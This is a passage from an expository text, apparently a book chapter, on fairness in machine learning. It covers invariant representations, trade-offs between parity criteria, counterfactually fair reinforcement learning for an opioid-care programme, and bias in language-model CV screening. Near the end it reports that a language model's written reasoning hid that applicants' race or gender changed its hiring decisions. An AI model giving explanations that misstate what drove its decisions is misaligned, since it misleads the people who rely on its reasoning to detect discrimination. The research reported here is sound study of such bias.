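Luo and colleagues set δ at 0.1 and trained FRG and six other methods 20 times on each of three datasets. FRG stayed within the chosen gap at least 90% of the time, and returned a representation at least 90% of the time. The other methods either exceeded the gap too often or predicted less accurately. Several passed on validation data but failed on new data. FRG's guarantee formally assumes the best possible adversary, but in practice FRG uses a trained one, so the held-out test guards against an unlucky data sample but not against an adversary that is too weak.

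### What invariance implies for decisions

Suppose a designer does achieve exact invariance. Let R be the set of representations that lead the agent to approve. The approval rate in a group is then the share of its members whose representation falls in R:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Z in R | A = a)

Under marginal invariance, Z has the same distribution in every group, so the right-hand side is the same for every group. This is demographic parity. Under class-conditional invariance, the same argument applies separately to people who would repay and people who would default:

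P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Z in R | A = a, Y = y)

The right-hand side is again the same for every group, which gives equalized odds. Both proofs require the decision to depend only on Z, so neither guarantee applies to an agent that also sees a postcode.

Demographic parity has a minimum cost in accuracy. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that any predictor satisfying it obeys

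error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ difference in base rates

In the lending example, 60 of the 100 applicants in group A = 1 would repay, and 40 of the 100 in group A = 0 would. If the lender approves q applicants in each group, it must make at least |60 − q| mistakes in the first and |40 − q| in the second, because the number of approvals differs from the number of repayers by that much. Whatever q is, these add up to at least 20, so the two groups' error rates add up to at least 0.2, even with a better network or more data.

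The lender with perfect foresight meets this limit exactly when it approves 50 applicants in each group. Its ten wrong refusals in group A = 1 and ten wrong approvals in group A = 0 give each group an error rate of 0.1, but the errors are of opposite kinds:

| | Group A = 1 | Group A = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| True positive rate | 50 of 60, or 83% | 40 of 40, or 100% |
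| False positive rate | 0 of 40, or 0% | 10 of 60, or 17% |

The lender satisfies demographic parity and accuracy parity but not equalized odds. Accuracy parity requires only that the overall error rate be the same in each group. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses it as an alternative to demographic parity because a perfect predictor can satisfy it even when base rates differ. The table shows that accuracy parity is a weak requirement, since it counts refusing someone who would repay and approving someone who would default as the same mistake.

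The bound can be met with all the errors in either group. Approving 40 from each group would put all 20 errors in group A = 1, and approving 60 would put them all in group A = 0. However the errors are divided, at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates. Zhao and Gordon warn that overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in one group. If group A = 0 made up 1% of applicants and all the errors fell on them, their error rate would be 20%, but the lender's overall error rate would be only 0.2%.

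Requiring only approximate parity lowers the minimum error. If the lender may keep a gap of 5 percentage points, the minimum falls from 0.2 to 0.15. An "error" here is only a disagreement with the recorded outcome, which may itself be biased.

### Calibration gives way too

As shown earlier, a useful representation cannot have both kinds of invariance when base rates differ. Each kind also conflicts with calibration by group. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives short proofs that are easy to follow with the lender's numbers.

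If scores are calibrated, the average score in each group equals that group's base rate, here 0.6 and 0.4. Marginal invariance requires the two averages to be equal, so calibrated scores cannot satisfy it.

For class-conditional invariance, let m₁ be the average score among people who would repay and m₀ the average among people who would default. Both are the same in the two groups. Calibration then requires

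0.6m₁ + 0.4m₀ = 0.6 and 0.4m₁ + 0.6m₀ = 0.4

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives m₁ − m₀ = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every repayer must have a score of 1 and every defaulter a score of 0, which requires a perfect predictor.

The same problem shows up in decisions. In the earlier example of equalized odds, the agent approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group. Of the approved applicants, 48 of 56 (86%) repay in group A = 1, but only 32 of 44 (73%) do in group A = 0, so approval is better evidence of repayment in group A = 1.

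Matsui Smola and Smola also prove a broader result about the many fairness criteria that compare the average of some quantity, such as the approval rate, in two groups. If the groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy any finite list of these criteria and still violate another. Passing every test on such a list therefore never shows that the groups are indistinguishable. But the violated criterion might compare a combination of inputs that no regulator would care about, so the theorem is a better argument against certificates of fairness than against checking for particular harms.

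### Results on seven prediction tasks

These proofs assume exact invariance, which real methods rarely achieve. Parikh and colleagues published the most direct test of what happens in practice in September 2026. They used five datasets of ordinary records and two tasks with chest X-rays:

- Adult: predicting high income, with sex as the protected attribute
- Dutch census: predicting a high-level occupation, by sex
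- Communities & Crime: predicting a high rate of violent crime in an area, by the Black share of its population
- Taiwan credit: predicting default, by sex
- COMPAS: predicting whether US defendants will reoffend, by race
- Chest X-rays: diagnosing edema and an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), by sex

For the ordinary records, they used flows because these reliably reduced decodability, and they varied the strength of alignment across 1,800 runs. For the X-rays, they compared flows, distribution matching and adversarial training in another 60 runs. The baseline was a model trained only for accuracy. To measure decodability, they trained several kinds of probe on separate data and reported the result from the most successful one.

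For the main results, they also changed the base rates by deleting half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer. In the Dutch data, 33% of women and 63% of men had high-level occupations. After the deletion, the training figures were 20% and 62%. The deletion makes conflicts between the criteria easier to see, but it also makes the drawbacks of removing the attribute larger than they would be with the real base rates.

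Each cell in the table has three figures, for the ordinary model, marginal invariance and class-conditional invariance, in that order. Task AUC measures how well the model predicts the outcome.

| Task | Task AUC | Decodability (AUC) | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.93 / 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.77 / 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
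| Communities & Crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.55 / 0.74 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| Edema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.64 / 0.62 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

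Marginal invariance nearly eliminated the parity gap in every task, though no method removed the attribute completely. On the Dutch data, the parity gap fell from 0.30 to 0.01, but the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31 and accuracy fell from 82% to 64%. The model also became badly calibrated. On average, it overestimated women's chances of having a high-level occupation by 22 percentage points and underestimated men's by the same amount, about twice the ordinary model's errors.

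The probes suggest why. Overall, sex became almost impossible to predict from the representation of the Dutch data. But among people with the same outcome, it became slightly easier to predict, with the AUC rising from 0.77 to 0.79. The encoder had to treat men and women with the same outcome differently to make the groups look alike overall, because their base rates differed.

The Dutch result is the most extreme of the seven. On COMPAS and both X-ray tasks, marginal invariance reduced the equalized-odds gap. The results also depend on the cut-off, which Parikh and colleagues chose to balance the two kinds of error on validation data. With a cut-off of 0.5, marginal invariance increased the gap on only one of the five datasets of ordinary records, the Dutch data. The lack of an increase on some of the other four came from the model making very few positive predictions for anyone, which is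 hardly an improvement. The evidence supports the claim that marginal invariance can create new unfairness, but not that it always does.

Class-conditional invariance did much better in the table. It lowered task AUC by at most 0.03 and reduced the equalized-odds gap everywhere except on Communities & Crime, where one group had fewer than 80 examples for some outcomes. However, the individual training runs listed in the appendix look worse. On Adult, the equalized-odds gap is between 0.41 and 0.48 in every listed run, which cannot average to the table's 0.08. On Taiwan credit, the gap is about the same as the ordinary model's. Other results in the appendix agree with the table, and the X-ray figures are not affected, but the evidence for class-conditional invariance on ordinary records is weaker than the table suggests.

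Parikh and colleagues also asked what happens when base rates change after training. Suppose that 50 in 100 applicants from each group would repay, and a lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters. It approves 50 applicants from each group, which satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. If the base rates then move to 60% in one group and 40% in the other, the same lender approves 56 and 44, which still satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity. The experiment showed the same pattern when models trained on data with equal base rates were tested on data in which the rates differed by increasing amounts. Under marginal invariance the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19, while under class-conditional invariance the equalized-odds gap stayed small, moving from 0.05 to 0.03. An unchanged model may therefore lose marginal invariance when the population changes.

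### When removing information still helps

Parikh and colleagues advise against marginal invariance unless base rates are nearly equal, and see no reason to prefer it to class-conditional invariance. They accept marginal invariance when a designer has no outcome labels for the population where the model will be used, because class-conditional alignment needs those labels. If only the final decision matters, adjusting the cut-offs may be enough. Aligning only the score also reduces task performance less than aligning the whole representation. On the Dutch data, it gave a similar parity gap with a task AUC of 0.81 instead of 0.71, though equalized odds still worsened.

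Parikh and colleagues also think weaker alignment can help. In the edema task, the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.10 to 0.02 at medium alignment strength, then rose to 0.05 at the highest strength. In the cardiomegaly task, it fell from 0.09 to 0.01, then rose to 0.05. The method seems to have first removed information the model did not need, then begun to overcorrect. Parikh and colleagues suspect that many of the benefits reported for invariance came from methods that had failed to achieve it. They advise keeping only as much information about the group as accurate and fair prediction requires, which may be more than none.

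*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) is more pessimistic. It proves that no method can be both effective and harmless when the model will face the same kind of data it trained on. An effective method removes sensitive information that ordinary training would have kept, and a harmless one keeps everything relevant to the task. The X-ray results, where decodability fell from 0.98 to about 0.6 and task AUC fell by only 0.01, suggest that the harm can be very small. The proof does not cover the case where the training data are distorted and do not resemble the people the model will later judge. A hospital whose old records underdiagnosed women might then gain accuracy by removing sex from the representation, but it could not confirm this by testing on those same records.

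## Keeping decisions invariant over many steps

Methods that remove a protected attribute from a representation usually assume that each person faces one decision. Invariance is harder to achieve for an agent that makes a decision about the same person every week, because the attribute can affect this week's observation directly, through last week's observation, and through the agent's response to it.

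### How an early influence carries forward

Suppose an agent helps people with chronic pain. Each week a patient reports a pain score, and the agent chooses between a recorded phone call and a live call from a counsellor. Members of one group tend to report less pain than they feel. Reinforcement learning uses the letter A for actions, so let Z be the protected attribute, equal to 1 for the group that under-reports and 0 for everyone else. The state S, which describes the patient's current situation, is the reported score. In the first two weeks it follows these invented rules:

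S₀ = U₀ − 2Z

S₁ = 0.5S₀ − Z + U₁

U₀ and U₁ are the parts that do not come from the group, like U in the income rule. Half of the first week's score carries over into the second week.

A patient with Z = 1, U₀ = 7 and U₁ = 4 reports 5 in the first week and 2.5 − 1 + 4 = 5.5 in the second. In the other group, the same person would have reported 7 and then 3.5 + 4 = 7.5. The direct effect, −Z, accounts for half of the 2-point gap in the second week. The other half carries over from the first week, when the report was 2 points too low.

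A designer who corrects only the direct effect adds 1 to the second report and gets 6.5. If the agent offers live calls to patients who score at least 7, this patient still does not get one. If the second rule also applies in every later week, the gap stays at 2 and the correction removes half of it each week.

The designer could instead compare the groups' average scores each week and add the difference. This works if the groups are otherwise alike and calls don't affect later reports. But suppose a live call lowers the next score by 1, and last week everyone with Z = 0 got one and nobody with Z = 1 did. Because of the agent's own past decisions, the averages then differ by only 1, half the real gap, and the corrected score is again 6.5.

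### Which parts of the past to hold fixed

Wang and colleagues extended counterfactual fairness from one decision to many. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state, the action and chance. A contextual Markov decision process adds a fixed context that changes how the process behaves. Here the context is the protected attribute:

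Sₜ = f(Z, Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Uₜ)

Rₜ = g(Z, Sₜ, Aₜ, Vₜ)

Uₜ and Vₜ are the individual parts of the state and the reward. Wang and colleagues assume that a patient's history is enough to work out these parts exactly, and that no hidden factor influences both the agent's actions and what follows them. The second assumption is safe when the records come from an earlier automated agent that acted only on information in the records.

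A decision at time t is counterfactually fair if

P(Aₜ(Z←z′) = a) = P(Aₜ(Z←z) = a), for every action a and every value z′

where z is the patient's actual attribute. As before, Z←z′ means changing the attribute and recomputing everything it affects, except that past actions stay as they really were.

Holding past actions fixed changes which scores the definition compares. The patient who reported 5 in the first week did not get a live call, but would have got one with a report of 7. The definition still compares 5.5 with 7.5, both scores without a call. If the past action could change too, the counterfactual score would be 6.5, because the call would have lowered it by 1. The fairness of this week's decision would then depend on last week's policy, which is why Wang and colleagues consider such a definition problematic.

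The drawback is that the agent does not have to make up for the missed call. Wang and colleagues also describe a stricter definition that requires the decision to be the same whatever treatment the person might have received before. An agent that satisfied it would correct for past unfairness but earn less, because it could no longer use what it knows about past treatment.

### Giving the agent every version of the patient

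As in the lending example, the agent receives a list of the person's possible states instead of the actual one. The patient's two weeks become (7, 5) and (7.5, 5.5), with the score for Z = 0 first in each pair.

Wang and colleagues prove that a policy is counterfactually fair if its only inputs are these lists of states, the matching lists of past rewards, and past actions. Changing the attribute changes none of these inputs, because the definition holds past actions fixed. They also prove that when the rules of the process stay the same over time, the best policy of this kind needs only the current list of states. A designer can therefore put the data in this form and then use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

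The method changes the training reward as well as the observations. It replaces each reward with an average of the person's counterfactual rewards:

R̃ₜ = P(Z = 0)Rₜ(Z←0) + P(Z = 1)Rₜ(Z←1)

Wang and colleagues point out that changing the states is enough to make the policy fair. They change the rewards to help the agent find the best fair policy, not as a fairness penalty.

Suppose, for example, that the groups are the same size and calls have no effect on rewards, which are always 6 in group Z = 0 and 4 in group Z = 1. An earlier agent gave live calls to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. In its records, patients who got a call have an average reward of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6, and the others have 4.4. A new agent that learns from these records but cannot see the groups would wrongly conclude that calls raise rewards. Averaging the rewards across groups prevents this error because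 every patient then has a reward of 5, with or without a call.

Nobody observes the counterfactual scores, so the method has to estimate them. It assumes that the individual parts are additive, which means that they are simply added to the rest of the formula, as U₁ is in the pain example. The method then goes through each patient's record in order:

1. Learn from the data what score to expect next, given a patient's group, last score and last treatment.
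2. Subtract the expected score from the actual one. Suppose U₁ is 3 on average. After a first report of 5, the expected second report for this patient is 2.5 − 1 + 3 = 4.5, so the actual report of 5.5 is 1 higher than expected.
3. Find the expected score in the other group, starting from the counterfactual first report of 7. This is 3.5 + 3 = 6.5.
4. Add the difference from step 2, which gives 7.5.

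The simpler corrections leave out step 3. Each week's counterfactual score depends on the previous week's, so the agent, once deployed, has to remember the last list. It also has to know each patient's group, just as the lender has to know each applicant's group to apply the averaging rule.

With estimated scores, the policy is only approximately fair. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the remaining unfairness, and this bound shrinks with the errors in the estimated scores and in the learned policy. In their simulations, unfairness fell as the number of people in the training data grew, but the policy's reward was lower than that of a policy that used every input. They suggest that a designer who finds this loss of reward too large could mix the two policies.

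### Matching percentiles

The additive assumption fails if group membership changes how strongly people's reports respond to their pain. Suppose actual pain is spread evenly between 0 and 10 in both groups. Members of group Z = 0 report it accurately, and members of group Z = 1 report half of it. A patient from group Z = 1 who reports 4 has a pain level of 8, and would have reported 8 in the other group. The additive method adds the difference between the groups' average reports, 5 and 2.5, to the patient's 4 and estimates 6.5.

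*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) matches percentiles between groups instead. In group Z = 1, where reports run from 0 to 5, a report of 4 is at the 80th percentile. The 80th percentile in group Z = 0 is 8, so the method maps 4 to 8, which is the right answer.

After the first week, the method finds the patient's percentile among members of the same group who had the same last score and the same treatment. It then looks up that percentile among members of the other group who had the same treatment and the patient's counterfactual last score. Few patients match exactly, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the percentiles with statistical models, usually at 99 levels from 1% to 99%. They do the same for rewards, then build the lists of states and the averaged rewards as Wang and colleagues do.

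The method assumes that the individual part of each variable is a single number, and that a higher number means a higher value of the variable in every group. Additive individual parts always meet the second condition, and so do many non-additive ones, including the halved pain reports. Zhang and colleagues prove that their assumptions are strictly weaker than the additive one.

The second assumption still rules out cases like the alternative income rule, under which people with the highest incomes in one group would have had the lowest in the other. Zhang and colleagues consider the assumption plausible when the individual part is a factor such as the pain a patient really feels, and less plausible when it represents factors that affect the groups in opposite ways. Using a single number is a problem when several unrelated influences cannot sensibly be combined.

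Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in simulations where they knew the true counterfactuals. They measured unfairness as the share of decisions that would have changed if the person's attribute had been different, with past actions fixed. In a simulation with non-additive individual parts and 1,000 people in the training data, this share was about 4%. It fell as they added people, and fell slightly when each person's record was longer. The extra data probably made the estimated states more accurate, even though errors in them could have built up over a longer record. When they broke the method's assumptions, unfairness rose only mildly and stayed among the lowest of the methods they compared. The method needed much more data in a simulation with 20 state variables instead of one or two.

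### The opioid study

Both methods grew out of PowerED, a trial of a 12-week telephone programme for patients at risk of harm from opioid painkillers. Every week a reinforcement learning agent assigned each patient a recorded call of less than 5 minutes, a recorded call of 5 to 10 minutes, or a 20-minute live call with a counsellor. The agent was designed to reduce opioid misuse while saving counsellors' time.

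The agent in the trial did not use protected attributes as inputs, but Wang and colleagues were concerned that it could still be unfair. They cite research finding that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, partly for cultural reasons, despite being more sensitive to pain. An agent that takes such reports at face value may give Hispanic patients fewer live calls.

Zhang and colleagues trained new policies on the records of 207 patients. The state was a patient's weekly scores for pain and for how much the pain interfered with daily life, and the reward was 7 minus the patient's self-reported opioid risk score. They considered four binary protected attributes, one at a time. The table shows the estimated share of decisions that would have changed if the attribute had been different, averaged over 50 runs.

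| Method | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, including the attribute | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Attribute omitted | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Additive method (Wang and colleagues) | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Percentile matching (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Omitting the attribute accounts for most of the improvement. For ethnicity, omission reduced the share from 46% to 17%, and percentile matching reduced it further to 10%. For sex, omission did better than percentile matching (6% versus 9%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have little connection with the pain scores, so omitting it would leave little to correct. In that case, errors in the estimated counterfactuals would add more unfairness than percentile matching removes.

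The fairer policies did not seem to perform much worse, but the data give little reason to think that any of the policies was much better than choosing treatments at random. For ethnicity, the average policy value, which is the estimated total of discounted rewards, was 57.36 with the attribute omitted, 57.26 with percentile matching, and 56.92 with random treatment. These differences are all smaller than the standard deviations across runs, which were between 0.66 and 0.77. If learning gains almost nothing over chance, losing some of that gain to fairness will make little difference to the policy value.

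### Whose counterfactuals?

The unfairness figures for real patients depend on estimated counterfactuals. Zhang and colleagues fitted their own percentile-matching model to the whole dataset, used it to estimate what each test patient would have reported in the other group, and checked whether the policy's decision would have changed. This test favors a policy trained on percentile-matched data, because the test and the training make the same assumptions about what patients would have reported. If those assumptions are wrong, the policy can score well and still be unfair. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are only as accurate as the estimated counterfactuals.

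Wang and colleagues had earlier analysed the same patients using a different model to generate the counterfactuals, which predicts an average score and adds random variation. In that analysis, unfairness for ethnicity was 0.21 when the attribute was omitted and 0.16 with their additive method. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the additive method was no better than omitting the attribute. The two analyses also differ in other ways, but each method did best when its designers chose the counterfactual model.

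A fairer test requires knowing what would have happened if a patient's attribute had been different. Zhang and colleagues fitted a simulator to the PowerED data so they could change a patient's attribute and observe the result. They trained policies on 1,000 simulated patients and tested them on 10,000 more.

| Attribute | Real patients: omitted | Real patients: percentile matching | Simulated patients: omitted | Simulated patients: percentile matching |
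|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.168 | 0.109 |
| Ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.091 |
| Sex | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.118 | 0.099 |
| Age | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.155 | 0.113 |

The results for education and age held up in the simulation, but those for ethnicity and sex were reversed. For ethnicity, the best result, a share of 0.053, came from a simple method that matches percentiles separately in each week and ignores the patient's history. The simulator is a model and may be wrong about real patients, but the reversal still leaves the impressive result for ethnicity, the attribute that motivated the research, in doubt.

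The simulation also shows a loss in performance that the real data were too noisy to reveal. For ethnicity, a policy with all inputs scored 0.53 more than random choice, while percentile matching scored 0.37 more, a gain about 30% smaller. Standard deviations were below 0.1, so the difference is probably real.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise with sex as the protected attribute, using data from 1,565 medical interns who in some weeks received a phone notification meant to improve their mood. On the real data, omission scored 0.07 and both sequential methods scored about the same. In a simulator fitted to those data, omission scored 0.096, percentile matching 0.039 and the additive method 0.015. Correcting the states can therefore work much better than omission, but the more general method is not always better. Zhang and colleagues accept that simpler methods may be preferable when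 there is little unfairness to remove.

### Making two groups' problems look alike

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues, 2024) describes another approach, which changes the agent's rewards and observations until the agent faces nearly the same problem with each group. This approach does not involve counterfactuals.

Two states are bisimilar if they bring the same reward and are equally likely to lead to each kind of state that can follow. An agent has no reason to care which of them it is in. A bisimulation metric measures how far two states are from this ideal. For a person in state s from group g and a person in state s′ from group g′, the distance under a given policy is

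d = |R(s, g) − R(s′, g′)| + γ × (distance between their next states)

where γ is the discount factor. The distance between next states uses the same formula again, so d covers differences arbitrarily far in the future. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues prove that the difference between the two people's expected long-term rewards is never greater than d.

The Bisimulator method aims for demographic parity, which here means that groups have similar expected long-term rewards, not similar approval rates. It compares people at similar positions in their own groups, such as the top quarter of each, and learns a correction to the reward that reduces the differences between them. It can also adjust how the agent's observations change over time. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent on the altered problem.

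The guarantee is limited to the altered rewards. A correction can make these rewards equal for two groups without changing anything that happens to the people in them, so the experiments have to show whether real outcomes improve.

In a lending simulation, applicants' credit scores rose when they repaid and fell when they defaulted, and one group started with lower scores. Bisimulator learned to show the agent scores that rose more after a repayment, and fell less after a default, for the disadvantaged group. Their actual scores, which determined whether they would repay, followed the original rules. In a college simulation, applicants with enough money could pay to raise their test scores. Bisimulator adjusted this price, which Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues compare to subsidising education. A real subsidy would change the applicants' circumstances as well as the agent's view of them.

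The table shows results with PPO, the learning algorithm that Fair-PPO builds on. Recall here is the true positive rate over the whole simulation. Group 2 is the disadvantaged group.

| Simulation | Method | Total reward | Recall, group 1 | Recall, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Plain PPO | 3,869 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Lending | Rewards and observations adjusted | 3,583 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lending | Rewards adjusted | 3,568 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
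| College | Plain PPO | 194 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| College | Rewards and observations adjusted | 192 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| College | Rewards adjusted | 191 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gap in recall disappeared in both simulations, and the lender lost only 7% of its profit. In a harder version of the lending problem, where repayment also depended on a hidden trait, profit was slightly higher than with plain PPO. The gap between the groups' actual credit scores also narrowed, from 3.02 to 2.24 in the simpler version. But recall does not count loans to people who default, so a lender that approved everyone would also have a recall of 1.00 in both groups.

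Adjusting the rewards alone worked about as well as adjusting both the rewards and the agent's observations. The experiments are evidence that a learned change to the reward can make an agent fairer, but they do not show any benefit from changing what it observes. The trained policy also receives each person's group as an input, so it can treat two people with identical scores differently. Although the method is meant to make groups look alike, it is closer to the reward penalties than to Wang and colleagues' invariant policies.

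### When the environment is unfair

An agent can treat two groups alike and still leave one worse off, because the world responds to them differently. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, separate this source of inequality from inequality caused by the agent's decisions.

Suppose an agent decides how many hours of coaching each worker gets, and its reward is the worker's pay. Employers pay according to the rule

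pay = skill + coaching + Z

so members of group Z = 1 get 1 extra for no good reason. They have a skill of 6 and receive 2 hours of coaching, which brings their pay to 9. Members of group Z = 0 have a skill of 4 and receive 1 hour, which brings their pay to 5.

To divide up the gap of 4, Deng and colleagues ask what members of group Z = 0 would earn if the employers treated them as members of group Z = 1, but their skill and coaching stayed the same. The answer is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The change from 5 to 6 is the natural direct effect of the attribute:

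direct effect = E[R(z₁, S(z₀), A(z₀))] − E[R(z₀)]

Here E means the average, z₀ and z₁ are the two groups, and S(z₀) and A(z₀) are the state and action that members of z₀ would naturally have. The remaining 3 points of the gap come from differences in skill and coaching. Deng and colleagues prove that the long-term gap between two groups is the discounted sum of such gaps at each step, and that the gap at each step can be split this way. Under their assumed causal structure, they also derive formulas for estimating the direct effect from data.

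An environment has dynamics fairness if the attribute has no direct influence on either the reward or the next state. If the direct effect is not zero on average, the environment lacks dynamics fairness. The employers' bonus of 1 violates dynamics fairness, and so does the −Z in the pain example, which lowers the second week's score even among patients who gave the same report in the first week.

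In an environment without dynamics fairness, treating people in equal positions equally will generally not produce equal results. If both groups of workers had a skill of 6 and received 2 hours of coaching, group Z = 0 would earn 8 and group Z = 1 would earn 9. Deng and colleagues conclude that equal long-term well-being then requires compensatory treatment, such as an extra hour of coaching for group Z = 0. In an environment with dynamics fairness, they think an agent should minimize differences in how it treats the groups, both to keep its decisions fair and because unequal treatment could widen the gap.

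### Fair actions and fair outcomes

Wang and colleagues define counterfactual fairness for agents in terms of actions, so each worker must get the same coaching as they would have got in the other group. Suppose a counterfactually fair agent gives everybody 1.5 hours. Group Z = 1 then earns 6 + 1.5 + 1 = 8.5, and group Z = 0 earns 4 + 1.5 = 5.5. The actions are fair, but the groups' earnings still differ by 3.

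An agent could equalize pay by giving 3 hours of coaching to group Z = 0 and none to group Z = 1, so that everybody earns 7. But each worker's coaching would then depend on their group, so the actions would no longer be counterfactually fair. No allocation satisfies both requirements here, because equal pay requires group Z = 0 to get exactly 3 more hours than group Z = 1.

Zhang and colleagues cite *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which balances counterfactual fairness of actions against counterfactual fairness of outcomes in a single decision.

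When decisions are repeated, the conflict can be temporary or permanent. Suppose coaching also raises a worker's skill in later years. An agent could give group Z = 0 extra coaching until the two groups' skills were equal. If employers paid group Z = 1 no bonus, the agent could then coach everyone equally, and pay would stay equal. If they did pay the bonus, the agent would have to keep giving group Z = 0 extra coaching for as long as the bonus lasted to keep pay equal.

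## Invariance in language-model agents

The policies in the opioid study receive a few weekly scores, and the patient's group is recorded in its own field. A language-model agent that screens job applicants reads free text, where names, schools, hobbies, languages and writing style can all reveal group membership, so the designer can't remove this information by deleting a column, just as with an X-ray. The designer can redact the text, instruct the model to ignore the attribute, train it to respond alike to paired inputs, or edit its activations while it runs.

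### Redacting the text

Redaction software applies unawareness to text by deleting names, pronouns and other direct identifiers before the model reads the CV. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how much demographic information this leaves behind. They had a language model write a nameless CV for each of 100 job advertisements from Singapore. They added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, with entries typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. One version might list Mandarin and a robotics club, and another Tamil and classical dance.

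Language models could identify applicants' ethnicity and gender almost perfectly, scoring between 0.93 and 1.00 for ethnicity and between 0.91 and 0.98 for gender on a scale where 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from applicants' languages alone. Its score for gender rose from 0.47 with languages only to 0.77 after adding activities, 0.86 after adding volunteering and 0.98 after adding hobbies.

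Eighteen models then compared each CV with a version that lacked the extra section. On average, the win rates of the most and least successful groups differed by 6.5 percentage points. Chinese men usually did best and Indian candidates worst. The added details were deliberately stereotyped, so real CVs may reveal less. Some details, such as a robotics club, could also be relevant to some jobs. But when Tan and colleagues changed only the language listed on CVs for jobs with no language requirement, the version listing Chinese won most often in all four models they tested. A redactor could delete languages too, but this would hide a real qualification from employers who need it.

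Descriptive wording is even harder to redact. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and asked five language models to estimate salaries. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men in every combination of model and prompt. On 300 of the CVs, they tested the name line separately from descriptions such as "technical lead" and "people manager". The male name line raised the estimate in four of eight combinations, and the male-coded descriptions raised it in all eight. Where the name line had a detectable effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. Deleting it would leave the rest, though some of that may be a response to apparent differences in experience.

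### Telling the model to ignore the attribute

An instruction is the easiest measure to apply. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested instructions on 111 CVs of information technology workers. The prompt told the model it was a candidate screening agent, provided a job description and a CV, and asked whether to interview the applicant. Each CV appeared with names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman. This flip test measured the difference in interview rates between groups.

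Every prompt also included one of four warnings against bias:

- a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a longer warning that also forbade favouring disadvantaged groups
- an instruction to check for hidden assumptions
- a statement of principles for fair hiring

The models were three commercial ones (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four with publicly available weights (Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B, Gemma-3 27B and Mistral Small 24B). Newer models have since replaced most of them.

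With a bare job description, the warnings seemed to work, and gaps were about 2 percentage points or less. When Karvonen and Marks added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and text about its culture from its careers page, the gaps grew to as much as 12 points. Mistral's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11, and the three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every significant gap favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

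The experiments show that the warnings failed, but the reason is less clear. The gaps were about the same after Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's statements about diversity, which suggests that those statements had not caused the models to favour some groups. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An instruction leaves the model able to use the attribute, so it has to work for every combination of employer, job and answer format. Assigning the model a fair-minded role was no more reliable. In Keita and colleagues' salary test, models showed the gap whether the prompt described a hurried recruiter or a senior expert with fairness training, and changing the role widened the gap in some models and narrowed it in others.

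The models' written reasoning also did not show that protected attributes affected their decisions. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, but it never mentioned race or gender in its explanations. It accepted one CV under the name Tamika Williams, saying that skills from government work would transfer to a technology company, but rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker, partly for lack of experience at a modern technology company.

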